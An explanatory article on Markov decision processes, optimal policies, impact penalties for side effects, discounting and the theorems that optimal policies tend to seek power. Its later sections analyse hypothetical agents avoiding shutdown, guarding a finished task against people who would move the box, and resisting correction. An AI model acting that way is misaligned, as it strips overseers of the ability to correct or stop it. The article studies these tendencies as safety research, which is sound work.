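# Optimal policies under a reward function, and how an impact penalty changes them

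## Rewards, discounting and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The designer writes a function that assigns the rewards instead of specifying the behaviour she wants, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. The best possible result of this search is called an optimal policy. It has a precise mathematical definition, and much theoretical work on AI safety concerns what an optimal policy would do. One worry in that work is collateral damage, since an agent that earns reward for one thing may ruin other things that the reward leaves out. Since the mid-2010s, several research groups have proposed subtracting an impact penalty from the reward, which grows with how much the agent has changed the world.

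### States, actions and rewards

The standard model for all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, write it as a list of five things, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, where the crate is, whether the vase is whole.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
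- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world passes into state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that, under T, the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter, treats this as a restriction on how the modeller describes states. If something in the past still matters for the future, the state has to record it, so if a broken vase has any later consequences, the state must keep recording the breakage. The agent doesn't need to feel or want anything, and the chapter counts whatever it cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors and the computation of its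 reward.

The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high and low battery, and up to three actions: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, the reward is −3 because someone has to rescue the robot. The MDP is complete once the modeller specifies the transition probabilities and the expected number of cans.

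### Return, policy and value

An agent that looked only at the next reward would do badly at most tasks. The quantity to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from a given moment on. If r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ the reward for the move after it, and so on, then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

A reward on move n is therefore multiplied by γ to the power n − 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth move adds about 0.39. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a reward of 1 arrives on every move forever. For γ below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future counts for nearly as much as the present. γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the task continues for another step, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) do in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering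 Future Tasks*, so γ = 0.9 would mean a one in ten chance of stopping at each step. The same formula covers a task with a definite end if the modeller adds a final state that leads only to itself and yields zero reward.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability π(a | s) for each action, in every state. This includes states the agent will never reach if it follows π.

The optimal value V*(s) is the greatest expected return that any policy can obtain from state s. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action must be a and the agent does as well as possible afterwards. Two equations tie them together:

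Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), with the sum over all next states s′

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

In words, the best expected return after action a is the reward for a plus the expected discounted value of the next state. These are the Bellman optimality equations, and in a finite MDP with γ below 1 they have exactly one solution. An optimal policy is one whose expected return equals V*(s) from every state s. Taking an action with the largest Q* in each state gives such a policy. A finite MDP always has at least one optimal policy, and it has several when actions tie for the largest Q*.

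### The no-op and what counts as a change

Work on side effects usually also assumes that the set of actions contains a no-op, ∅, which means doing nothing for one step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) take the no-op to have the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

With a no-op available, "changing the world" gets a plain sense. The agent changes the world when it brings about a state other than the one that doing nothing would have brought. In symbols, action a changes the world in state s if T(· | s, a) differs from T(· | s, ∅), where the dot stands for all possible next states at once. (One can let the "nothing" begin at the agent's last step or at the very start, a choice that goes by the name of the baseline.)

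This notion of change is broad and sometimes counterintuitive. The hands of a clock move whether or not the agent acts, so their movement doesn't count as a change made by the agent. A robot that rolls one square to the left has changed the world, since its own position is part of the state. A robot also changes the world if it catches a falling vase, but not if it lets the vase fall. Doing nothing is only the point of comparison, and it can lead to bad outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) note that the agent does not cause these outcomes, so they are not side effects of its actions.

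### Two routes to a goal

In a small example with γ = 0.9, a robot in a room gets a one-time reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the world then continues without further reward. The short route to the goal takes two moves, the first of which breaks a vase. The long route takes four moves, the first of which shifts a crate. The robot can also stay where it is. Every move is deterministic.

| | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing for ever |
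|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to the goal | 2 | 4 | never arrives |
| Effect of the first move | breaks the vase | shifts the crate | none |
| Discounted reward | 0.9¹ × 1 | 0.9³ × 1 | 0 |
| Return from the start | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0 |

V* at the start is thus 0.9, and every optimal policy breaks the vase on the first move.

Doing nothing for ever has a return of 0, but the value of the no-op at the start, Q*(start, ∅), is 0.81 because Q* fixes only the first action. A robot that idles for one move can still take the short route, break the vase and arrive on move three, for a return of 0.9². In this example, that is a higher return than it would get by going round the vase.

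The robot breaks the vase because the detour lowers its return by 0.171 and the reward function R has no term for vases to offset that loss. It would do the same for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, because the short route is worth γ, the long one is worth γ³, and γ is larger than γ³. At γ = 0.99 the gap is only about 0.02, which a person might well consider too small to justify breaking a vase, but an optimal policy still takes the short route. Without discounting, both routes would be worth 1, and the reward would still give no reason to spare the vase.

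### The side-effects problem

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the designer did not want. Breaking the vase is a clear example, but shifting the crate is less clear, since either route changes something and most designers would presumably mind a shifted crate less than a broken vase.

The vase example comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed side effects among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If a reward covers only one aspect of a large environment, they argued, an agent that optimises it is implicitly indifferent to all the others, and may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. A designer who foresees the vase can add a penalty for breaking it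 (in the two-route example, any penalty above 0.171 would do). But the robot might also short an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such side effect in advance. Krakovna and colleagues relate this difficulty to the frame problem, the problem of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons for addressing side effects in general rather than task by task. Side effects can be similar across very different tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. They are also probably bad on average, because the world may already reflect people's preferences before the agent arrives.

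Standard advice on writing rewards makes designers more likely to leave out side effects. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces and lose the game. A designer who follows this advice strictly for an agent in a room with a vase will reward only the goal and leave out the vase. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, has an environment with this omission. Its reward encourages the agent only to reach a goal, with a box in the way. A separate performance function, which represents what the designer cares about, deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can't get it out.

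Damage can come from a flaw in the reward or from imperfect learning. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, count only side effects that would remain if an oracle supplied an optimal policy for the reward as written. This excludes damage done while an agent is still exploring, which belongs to the separate field of safe exploration. The broken vase in the two-route example counts because the optimal policy breaks it. A poorly trained robot might take the long route by mistake and spare the vase, but better training would lead it to take the short route and break the vase.

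### A penalty on impact

The proposed remedy keeps the task reward and subtracts something from it:

new reward = task reward − λ × impact

or R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · I(s, a), where I is some measure of how far the agent has changed the world. The number λ (lambda), zero or larger, is the penalty strength. At λ = 0 the original problem returns.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) described this general form in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, with very powerful systems in mind. They hoped that a system with the goal of making paperclips and a suitable penalty would make a few more paperclips and otherwise disturb nothing. Their formula is U = u − μR, where u is the active goal, μ is the penalty strength and R is the penalty, not the reward. They measured impact against a world in which the system was never successfully turned on. They also wanted u to have an upper bound that was not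 too hard to approach, and R to be unbounded above, so that the system could not justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain on its goal.

Two later groups defined specific measures of impact in an MDP. Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder other states have become to reach. Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how much the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards has changed.

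An impact penalty subtracts an amount from the reward instead of forbidding harm outright, because a strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out some useful tasks whatever their reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With a sensible λ, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from breaking the eggs. The approach therefore depends on λ and on a measure I that ranks changes roughly as people would. Turner and colleagues suggest, loosely, that λ reflects how strongly the designer suspects that her reward function is wrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, using a statistical method that bounds the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) still found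 a formal definition of low impact elusive.

Turner and colleagues also note that, in their own version, replacing R with R′ while keeping the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor gives another MDP. This MDP has its own V*, Q* and optimal policies. These policies maximise R′ as fully as the old ones maximised R, and they will lower the penalty in whatever way gives up the least reward under R, whether or not the designer had that way in mind.

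## What it means to be optimal from every state

A finite MDP always has an optimal policy, but it is not obvious why. One policy might do better than another from the kitchen and worse from the hall, and then neither is better overall. With only 10 states and 4 actions there are already 4¹⁰, about a million, ways to fix one action per state, and the definition alone doesn't guarantee that any of them is best everywhere. A theorem does:

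In a finite MDP with γ below 1, there is a single policy that takes a fixed action in each state and has expected return V*(s) from every state s.

The maximum in V*(s) also covers policies that choose actions at random and policies that use the full history. So neither randomness nor memory can improve on the best policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues credit this result to Richard Bellman in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (2022). Their proof also covers countably infinite states, provided there are finitely many actions and the rewards are bounded.

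### The proof

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a chapter of the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It states the result but leaves out parts of the proof, which Flemming (2024) supplies in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*. The argument starts from the two Bellman optimality equations, combined here into one:

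V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V* satisfies this equation because of the Markov property. Once the agent is in s′, how it got there doesn't affect what can follow, so the best it can expect from then on is V*(s′).

The right-hand side can also be used to improve a guess. Putting any table of numbers V, one for each state, into the right-hand side produces a new table. If the largest gap between two tables V and W in any state is d, then after one update the largest gap is at most γd. For a fixed action, the reward is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out of the difference. The averages over the next states differ by at most d, and the factor γ reduces this to γd. Choosing the best action cannot widen the gap. If the best action is worth 10 in one calculation and no action's value differs by more than 1 between the two, that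 action is worth at least 9 in the other, so the best action there is also worth at least 9.

The equation therefore has only one solution, V*. If V and W both solved it, the update would leave both tables unchanged, so their gap d would satisfy d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0. Repeated updates also approach V* from any starting guess, because each one multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 updates.

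A policy π attains V* if, in each state, it takes an action that maximizes the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state. By the Bellman optimality equation, this maximum equals V*(s) in every state s. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that V*(s) equals the expected discounted reward π collects in its first n moves, plus γⁿ times the expected V* of the state it then reaches. Since V* is bounded and γ < 1, the last term goes to zero as n grows, so the expected return of π from s is exactly V*(s). This holds for every s, so π is optimal from every state.

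The example of the robot with the vase and the crate illustrates the updates. The robot can now also turn back along the long route, and the first guess is 0 in every state.

| State | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | through the vase |
| Past the broken vase | 1 | 1 | 1 | on to the goal |
| Long route, 1 move along | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | on, or back to the start |
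| Long route, 2 moves along | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | on |
| Long route, 3 moves along | 1 | 1 | 1 | on to the goal |
| Goal reached | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

A fourth update changes nothing, so the numbers in the fourth column are V*, and the last column describes every optimal policy.

The condition that γ is below 1 cannot simply be dropped. Flemming gives an example with three cells in a row, where the agent receives a reward of 1 only for reaching the third. Without discounting, V* is 1 in cells 1 and 2, and so is Q* for every action there, because a step in the wrong direction does not reduce the total reward if the agent still reaches cell 3 later. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever therefore always takes an action with the largest Q*, yet never receives the reward. With γ = 0.9, Q* in cell 2 is 0.81 for going left and 1 for going right, so going left is no longer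 optimal.

Flemming also proves that, for γ below 1, a policy is optimal if and only if there is no state where the agent could get a higher return by taking a different action once and then following the policy again. Checking a policy therefore means considering only one changed action at a time, but doing so in every state, including those the policy never enters.

### States the policy would never enter

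From the start, an optimal robot goes through the vase and reaches the goal in two moves. It never enters the long route, but an optimal policy still contains the right action for each square there. If someone puts the robot down two moves along the long route, it continues to the goal for a return of 0.9, because going back and taking the short route would return only 0.729. The vase then survives under the same reward function.

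If someone instead carries the robot back to the start each time it sets off, it sets off again. The policy keeps no record of the interruptions and takes the action with the largest Q* in whatever state the robot is in, though an onlooker could easily take this for persistence. A reward function that favors heading for the goal still favors it after any disturbance that leaves the goal within reach.

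An optimal policy must earn the highest possible return from every state, so a policy that does so only from the start is not optimal. Consider one that goes through the vase to the goal, but stands still forever in every state off that path. Its return from the start is 0.9, which equals V*(start), so someone who only watches it from the start couldn't tell it from an optimal policy. But if it is placed two moves along the long route, it stays there and earns 0, when 0.9 was available.

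This freedom also appears in the discounted occupancy measure, a quantity used in the MDP lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*. For each state and action, it is the sum over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at step t. The expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these totals. If the policy never visits a state from a given start, the totals for that state are zero, so the action it takes there has no effect on the return from that start. In the notes, the action in such states is chosen arbitrarily.

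The two notions agree when the model includes the disturbance. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on the first move one time in a thousand and it ends up two moves along the long route. The policy that stands still there now loses 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.0008, of its expected return from the start. This loss is tiny, but it means the policy is no longer best even from the start. In general, with γ above 0, a policy that is best from one start must also be best from every state it has some chance of reaching. Being optimal from every state also covers events that have zero probability in the model. A learned policy is not guaranteed to be optimal in states that training rarely or never reached.

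### When the state has to hold more

If the state description omits something that affects the future, choosing one fixed action for each described state may no longer be enough to act optimally.

A deadline is the simplest case. Suppose the robot's world ends after a set number of moves, and a spot one move from the start gives a single reward of 0.2. With two moves left, the robot at the start should go for the goal, which is worth 0.9. With one move left, it can't reach the goal and should take the 0.2, so no single action at the start is right in both cases. The usual fix is to include the number of moves left in the state, which gives an ordinary MDP again. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime of this sort, in which the agent counts rewards up to a given step and ignores later ones.

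Hidden state causes a more serious problem. Suppose a corridor has three squares, with a goal worth 1 in the middle. A robot starts at either end with equal probability, and the two ends look the same to it. If it knew where it was, it would earn 1 from either end. If it always goes right, it earns 1 from the left end but bumps into the wall forever at the right end, for an average of 0.5. Tossing a coin before each move raises the average to about 0.91 with γ = 0.9, because the robot eventually reaches the goal from either end. Going right once, then left if that fails, raises it to 0.95. So chance and memory can both help when the agent can't see the whole state, while the theorem shows that neither can help when the state is fully visible. The theorem applies again if the modeller replaces the hidden state with the agent's probabilities for where it is, although this can make the set of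 states very large or infinite.

The third difficulty arises when the reward depends on the past. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe a diner who chooses pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same food twice in a row. The reward for pizza tonight depends on last night's dinner, so the state has to include it. In the robot example, the state must likewise record whether the robot has collected the reward for reaching the goal, because that reward comes only once. A hard limit on a second total, such as the damage done over a whole run, can also mean that no single policy is optimal from every state, since the best policy may depend on where the run began.

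### Why the plan stays best

For an optimal policy, it makes no difference whether the agent plans its whole course at the start or works out the best action again at every step, because discounting keeps the relative weights of future rewards the same over time. A reward 5 steps away has γ² times the weight of one 3 steps away. Two steps later, the same rewards are 3 and 1 steps away, and the ratio of their weights is still γ². All the remaining weights have grown by the same factor, so the same plan still has the largest total.

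Other ways of discounting lack this property. A well-known alternative in economics is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ (kappa) means more impatience. Lattimore and Hutter mention a common pattern in people's choices. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have gone by they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. With κ = 0.2 per day, hyperbolic discounting reproduces this, while exponential discounting with γ = 0.95 does not:

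| | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, judged on day 0 | 14.29 | 15.28 | $110 |
| Hyperbolic, judged on day 30 | 100 | 91.67 | $100 |
| Exponential, judged on day 0 | 21.46 | 22.43 | $110 |
| Exponential, judged on day 30 | 100 | 104.50 | $110 |

A more impatient exponential agent, with γ = 0.9, would choose the $100, but it would do so on both days.

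Lattimore and Hutter attribute to the economist Robert Strotz (1955) the result that, among discount rules that depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only one that never leads to a change of plan. If the ratio between the weights of two future rewards changed as they came nearer, one could choose the sizes of the rewards so that the agent's preference flipped. The ratio between the weights for n and n + 1 steps must therefore be the same for all n, which gives the weights 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent keeps to its plan in every environment exactly when its weights at each age are its original weights for the remaining steps, multiplied by a constant. An agent with a fixed lifetime meets this condition, but one that always counts only the next two rewards does not.

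An agent with a moving horizon can do very badly. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can take a single reward at any step, and the reward keeps growing while it waits. It is 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next, so it waits. On the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It waits forever and collects nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 compares discounted values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583 for the first four steps, and plans to take the reward on the third. On the third step, taking 3/4 at once is still better than a discounted 0.72 for waiting one more step, so it carries out the plan.

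*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in that the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. An agent that predicted them correctly could treat its later selves as other players in a game, as Lattimore and Hutter propose, or it might give up some reward to restrict its later choices. But the game can have several solutions with different rewards. In the example of the growing reward it has two, one in which the agent takes 1/2 at once and one in which it takes 2/3 on the second step. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent discounting. Time inconsistency may do little harm in practice. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth also have a moving horizon, and they seem rarely to have serious trouble of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter also calculate that small departures from exponential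 discounting, such as rounding errors, lose little reward.

### Ties

When actions tie for the largest Q* in a state, an optimal policy can always take the same one or choose among them at random, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out. Ties are very common. *The Fundamental Theorem* gives the example of an action that the modeller duplicates under a new name. The copy ties with the original wherever the original was best.

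The robot's table of updates contains a more important tie. After one move along the long route, the robot is three moves from the goal whether it continues or goes back and breaks the vase. Both options are worth 0.81, so from that state one optimal policy spares the vase and another breaks it.

Once the robot has reached the goal and collected its single reward, no further reward is available, so V* is 0 and Q* is 0 for every action. Every action is therefore optimal, whether the robot stands still, drives in circles, pushes the crate back to where it was, or knocks over whatever else is in the room. The zero has no special meaning, because adding 1 to the reward for every action in every state would raise all values by the same amount and leave the same policies optimal.

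Small changes to the reward break ties like this. If every action except the no-op carries a penalty of 0.001, standing still becomes the only optimal behaviour after the goal. If a reward of 0.001 is still available somewhere in the room and the robot can reach it without penalty, the robot must collect it to act optimally. When the tie is exact, the outcome depends on how the software chooses among equally valued actions. If it takes the first one on its list, the robot stands still when that action is the no-op and drives on until something stops it when that action is "forward".

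## When maximising reward requires changing the world

Until the robot in the vase example collects its only reward, every idle step lowers its return. After that, it can do anything, including nothing, without lowering its return. In general, whether a reward maximiser acts on the world from nearly every state depends on how much reward it can get by keeping still. For the simplest kind of world, one equation gives the answer.

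### The cost of waiting

Suppose the world stands still whenever the agent does, so that a no-op in state s leads back to s. The value of the no-op is then

Q*(s, ∅) = R(s, ∅) + γV*(s)

The no-op is optimal in s if this equals V*(s), which happens exactly when

V*(s) = R(s, ∅) / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the return from doing nothing for ever. So in a world of this kind, doing nothing for even one step is optimal only if doing nothing for ever is optimal too. After that step the agent faces the same choice as before, so if acting is better then, it was already better a step earlier.

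The loss from a single no-op is V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅), or (1 − γ)V*(s) − R(s, ∅). If waiting earns nothing and a positive return is available, the loss from each step of delay is (1 − γ)V*(s). For the robot at the start, with γ = 0.9, this is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, since it gets 0.9 by leaving at once and 0.81 by leaving one step later. Ten idle steps would reduce its return by about 0.59.

A designer can use the same number to work out how large a reward for each no-op at the start would keep the robot at home. If the reward is below 0.09 per step, the robot still leaves immediately and breaks the vase. Above 0.09, it never leaves, because standing still forever is worth more than 0.9. The reward needed to keep an agent still is higher when the agent has better opportunities elsewhere.

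At γ = 0, V*(s) is the largest immediate reward, so the no-op is optimal whenever no other action earns more. The robot is two moves from the goal and no first action earns it a reward, so staying is as good as leaving at γ = 0, but leaving is better for any γ above 0.

As γ approaches 1, the agent loses almost nothing by delaying a one-time reward. At γ = 0.99 the robot loses about 0.01 per idle step, and at γ = 1 it could wait a million steps without loss, provided it eventually went. Delay still matters when the reward repeats forever. If one move would take the agent to a state that yields 1 on every later step, one step of delay reduces the total by γ, which is close to a full step's reward when γ is close to 1. At γ = 1 the total is infinite, so theorists often compare average reward per step instead, which a finite delay does not affect.

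### One state in a hundred

In a simple example, the world has n states, and the agent can stay where it is or move to any other state in one step. Each action earns the reward of the state it leads to, and no two states have the same reward. If M is the largest reward, V* is M/(1 − γ) in every state, because the agent can go straight to the best state and stay there. Doing nothing earns the current state's reward, so the condition above holds only in the state with reward M. The agent stays in that state and moves from the other n − 1, so with 100 states, doing nothing is optimal in 1% of them.

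That is about the strongest case for thinking a reward maximiser is restless, yet the agent moves at most once and then stands still for ever. The number of states in which it would act is a poor guide to how much of its time it spends acting.

The result also depends on states having different rewards. If 40 of the 100 states share the highest reward, an agent that starts in any of them can stay where it is and still act optimally. Such ties should be common in practice, since a reward for one task usually ignores most of the world. If every state has the same reward c, V* is c/(1 − γ) everywhere and every policy is optimal, including the one that never moves.

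### Guarding a finished task

Few real environments stand still. Suppose an agent has put a box where it belongs and earns 1 on every step that begins with the box in place. On each step there is a 10% chance that a passer-by removes it for good. With γ = 0.9, the value V of leaving the box unguarded satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V

where one 0.9 is the discount factor and the other is the chance that the box survives the step. This gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. If the agent can prevent the removal at no cost, say by standing in the doorway, the box stays for ever and the value is 10.

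The task is finished in the ordinary sense, but an agent that does nothing for ever gives up almost half of the available return. One careless step before the agent is in position lowers the return by 0.9. The agent would also give up as much as 4.74 of reward, once, for a lock on the door. The reward function has no term for the passer-by's reasons for moving the box, however good they may be.

Rarer threats matter less to an impatient agent than to a patient one:

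| Chance of removal per step | γ | Value unguarded | Value guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 9.17 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 90.99 | 100 |

A threat of one in a thousand puts less than 1% of the value at risk at γ = 0.9, and 9% at γ = 0.99.

All this depends on the designer rewarding a lasting condition. If the designer instead rewards the delivery once, V* is 0 afterwards, so guarding the box has the same value as every other action.

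Waiting can also be optimal when the world changes by itself. A robot that needs the lift should wait at the doors until they open, even though waiting there forever would earn it nothing. The equation for a static world therefore doesn't apply. In general, the no-op ∅ is optimal in state s when R(s, ∅) + γ E[V*(s′)] = V*(s), where s′ is the state that follows the no-op. Whether this holds depends on how the world changes in the meantime.

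### Averaging over many rewards

Each of these examples concerns an optimal agent for one fixed reward function. A well-known set of theorems instead holds the environment fixed and varies the reward function. They were motivated by the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. According to this thesis, some means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help with so many different ends that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the thesis for optimal policies in MDPs, under stated conditions.

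In the paper's main example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave. The others lead to a left room and a right room, and the agent cannot return to the junction from either. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of these two states or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one and must leave the other on the next step. The agent's reward depends on which state it is in.

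A state's visit distributions describe what the agent can do from it. Each one is the discounted occupancy measure of a policy with the actions left out, so it gives only the discounted number of visits to each state. The shutdown state has only one, with 1/(1 − γ) visits to that state and none to any other. Each of the two lasting states in the right room has three: stay, cross over and stay there, or alternate forever. A policy's return depends only on its visits and the rewards, so the set of visit distributions contains everything about the environment needed to determine which policies are optimal. Alternating is never the only best choice, because if one state has a higher reward, the agent does better by staying there. Turner and colleagues can therefore leave such dominated options out of the count.

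They then define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of V*(s) − R(s) over reward functions

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor in front converts the discounted total into something like reward per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

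If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER in the shutdown state is 1/2, the mean of one draw, because the agent receives the same reward at every step. In a lasting state of the right room, the agent can pick the better of two rewards, so POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. In the lasting state of the left room, POWER is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because the agent can collect the second state's reward only every other step.

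In the world with n mutually reachable states, every state has a POWER of n/(n + 1), which is the highest that n states allow and about 0.99 for 100 states. No move there increases POWER, yet an optimal agent moves from 99 states out of 100. Evidence that an agent changes the world is therefore not automatically evidence that it gains POWER, or vice versa.

The definition assumes that the agent finds an optimal policy for every reward. Turner and colleagues note that some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They also define a variant that uses only the best policies the agent knows about. Under this variant, a state whose best options can be reached only through a few of an astronomical number of actions may offer less power than a state with fewer options that are easy to find.

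### The permutation argument

POWER depends on which rewards go into the average. If the only reward considered is one for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. The theorems use a symmetry to avoid picking a particular average.

Suppose going left is optimal under some reward function and going right is not. Swapping the rewards of matching states gives each state in the right room the reward of its counterpart on the left, and vice versa. The right room contains a copy of the left room's options, so the agent can now earn on the right whatever it could earn on the left before the swap. Going right is now optimal and going left is not. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so those that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right. The agent can also remain in the right room's second state, an option that has no counterpart on the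 left and can make going right better but never worse.

"Most reward functions" has a technical meaning here. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by reassigning its rewards among the states. Action a tends to be optimal over action a′ if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make a optimal and a′ not optimal as do the reverse.

The smallest interesting orbit, that of a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other seven, has eight members. Three put the reward in the right room and favour going right, three favour going left, one favours shutdown, and one puts the reward at the junction, where all three exits tie. Right therefore beats shutdown by three to one and ties with left, and a tie is enough under the definition. In other orbits, more members favour right than left.

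So "most" can mean half, excluding ties. A constant reward satisfies the definition trivially, because its orbit has only one member, which favours nothing. The definition also gives every member of an orbit the same weight, although Turner and colleagues say that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

The result's scope depends on γ. At γ = 0 with independent draws, left and right are equally likely to be optimal, since only the next state's reward matters. The theorem for all γ requires close symmetries, and the agent must be able to reach the states beyond the two exits only by taking those exits. A broader theorem covers γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters. If an agent has to settle in one of 100 states and all their rewards differ, a given state has the highest reward in exactly 1% of permutations. If that state is a spot on the floor, an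 optimal robot tends not to idle there, though it may well idle on another spot. If it is a shutdown state, the robot tends not to enter it at all, because it could never leave. In Pac-Man, where the player can reach thousands of other lasting situations by staying alive, most reward functions in this sense favour avoiding the ghosts, though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The theorems are not true by definition, since an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In another example by Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east to one with POWER 2/3. Yet north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3, because going north adds just one end state, which is the best one in a third of cases.

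They also suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase immediately, because a broken vase reduces the agent's options. The robot of the earlier sections is an exception, since every optimal policy for its reward breaks the vase on the first move. Its reward is the same whether the robot reaches the goal with the vase whole or broken, while most permutations of that reward would distinguish the two outcomes. A reward that ignores vases is therefore rare in its orbit, but a designer who thinks only of the task will write one.

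### How far the theorems go

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not prove this, and they caution that their paper does not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner made a bolder claim. He argued that because most possible goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction.

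Any such claim has counterexamples, because some reward functions favour the opposite. If the reward is 1 for the no-op and 0 for every other action, the only optimal policy in any MDP is to do nothing forever. More generally, for any policy that fixes one action per state, a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other makes that policy the only optimal one. So knowing only that an agent is optimal for some reward function doesn't rule out any behaviour. Rewards that depend only on the state are a little more restrictive, as the alternating agent in the right room illustrates, but a constant reward still makes every policy optimal.

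Any prediction therefore requires an assumption about which rewards are likely. The permutation argument gives equal weight to all rearrangements of a reward. The main dispute is over whether this resembles how agents actually acquire their goals.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption of ignorance and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with random desires. Each way the world might turn out gets a value independently of the others. These values all have the same mean, and each is as likely to fall above it by a given amount as below it.

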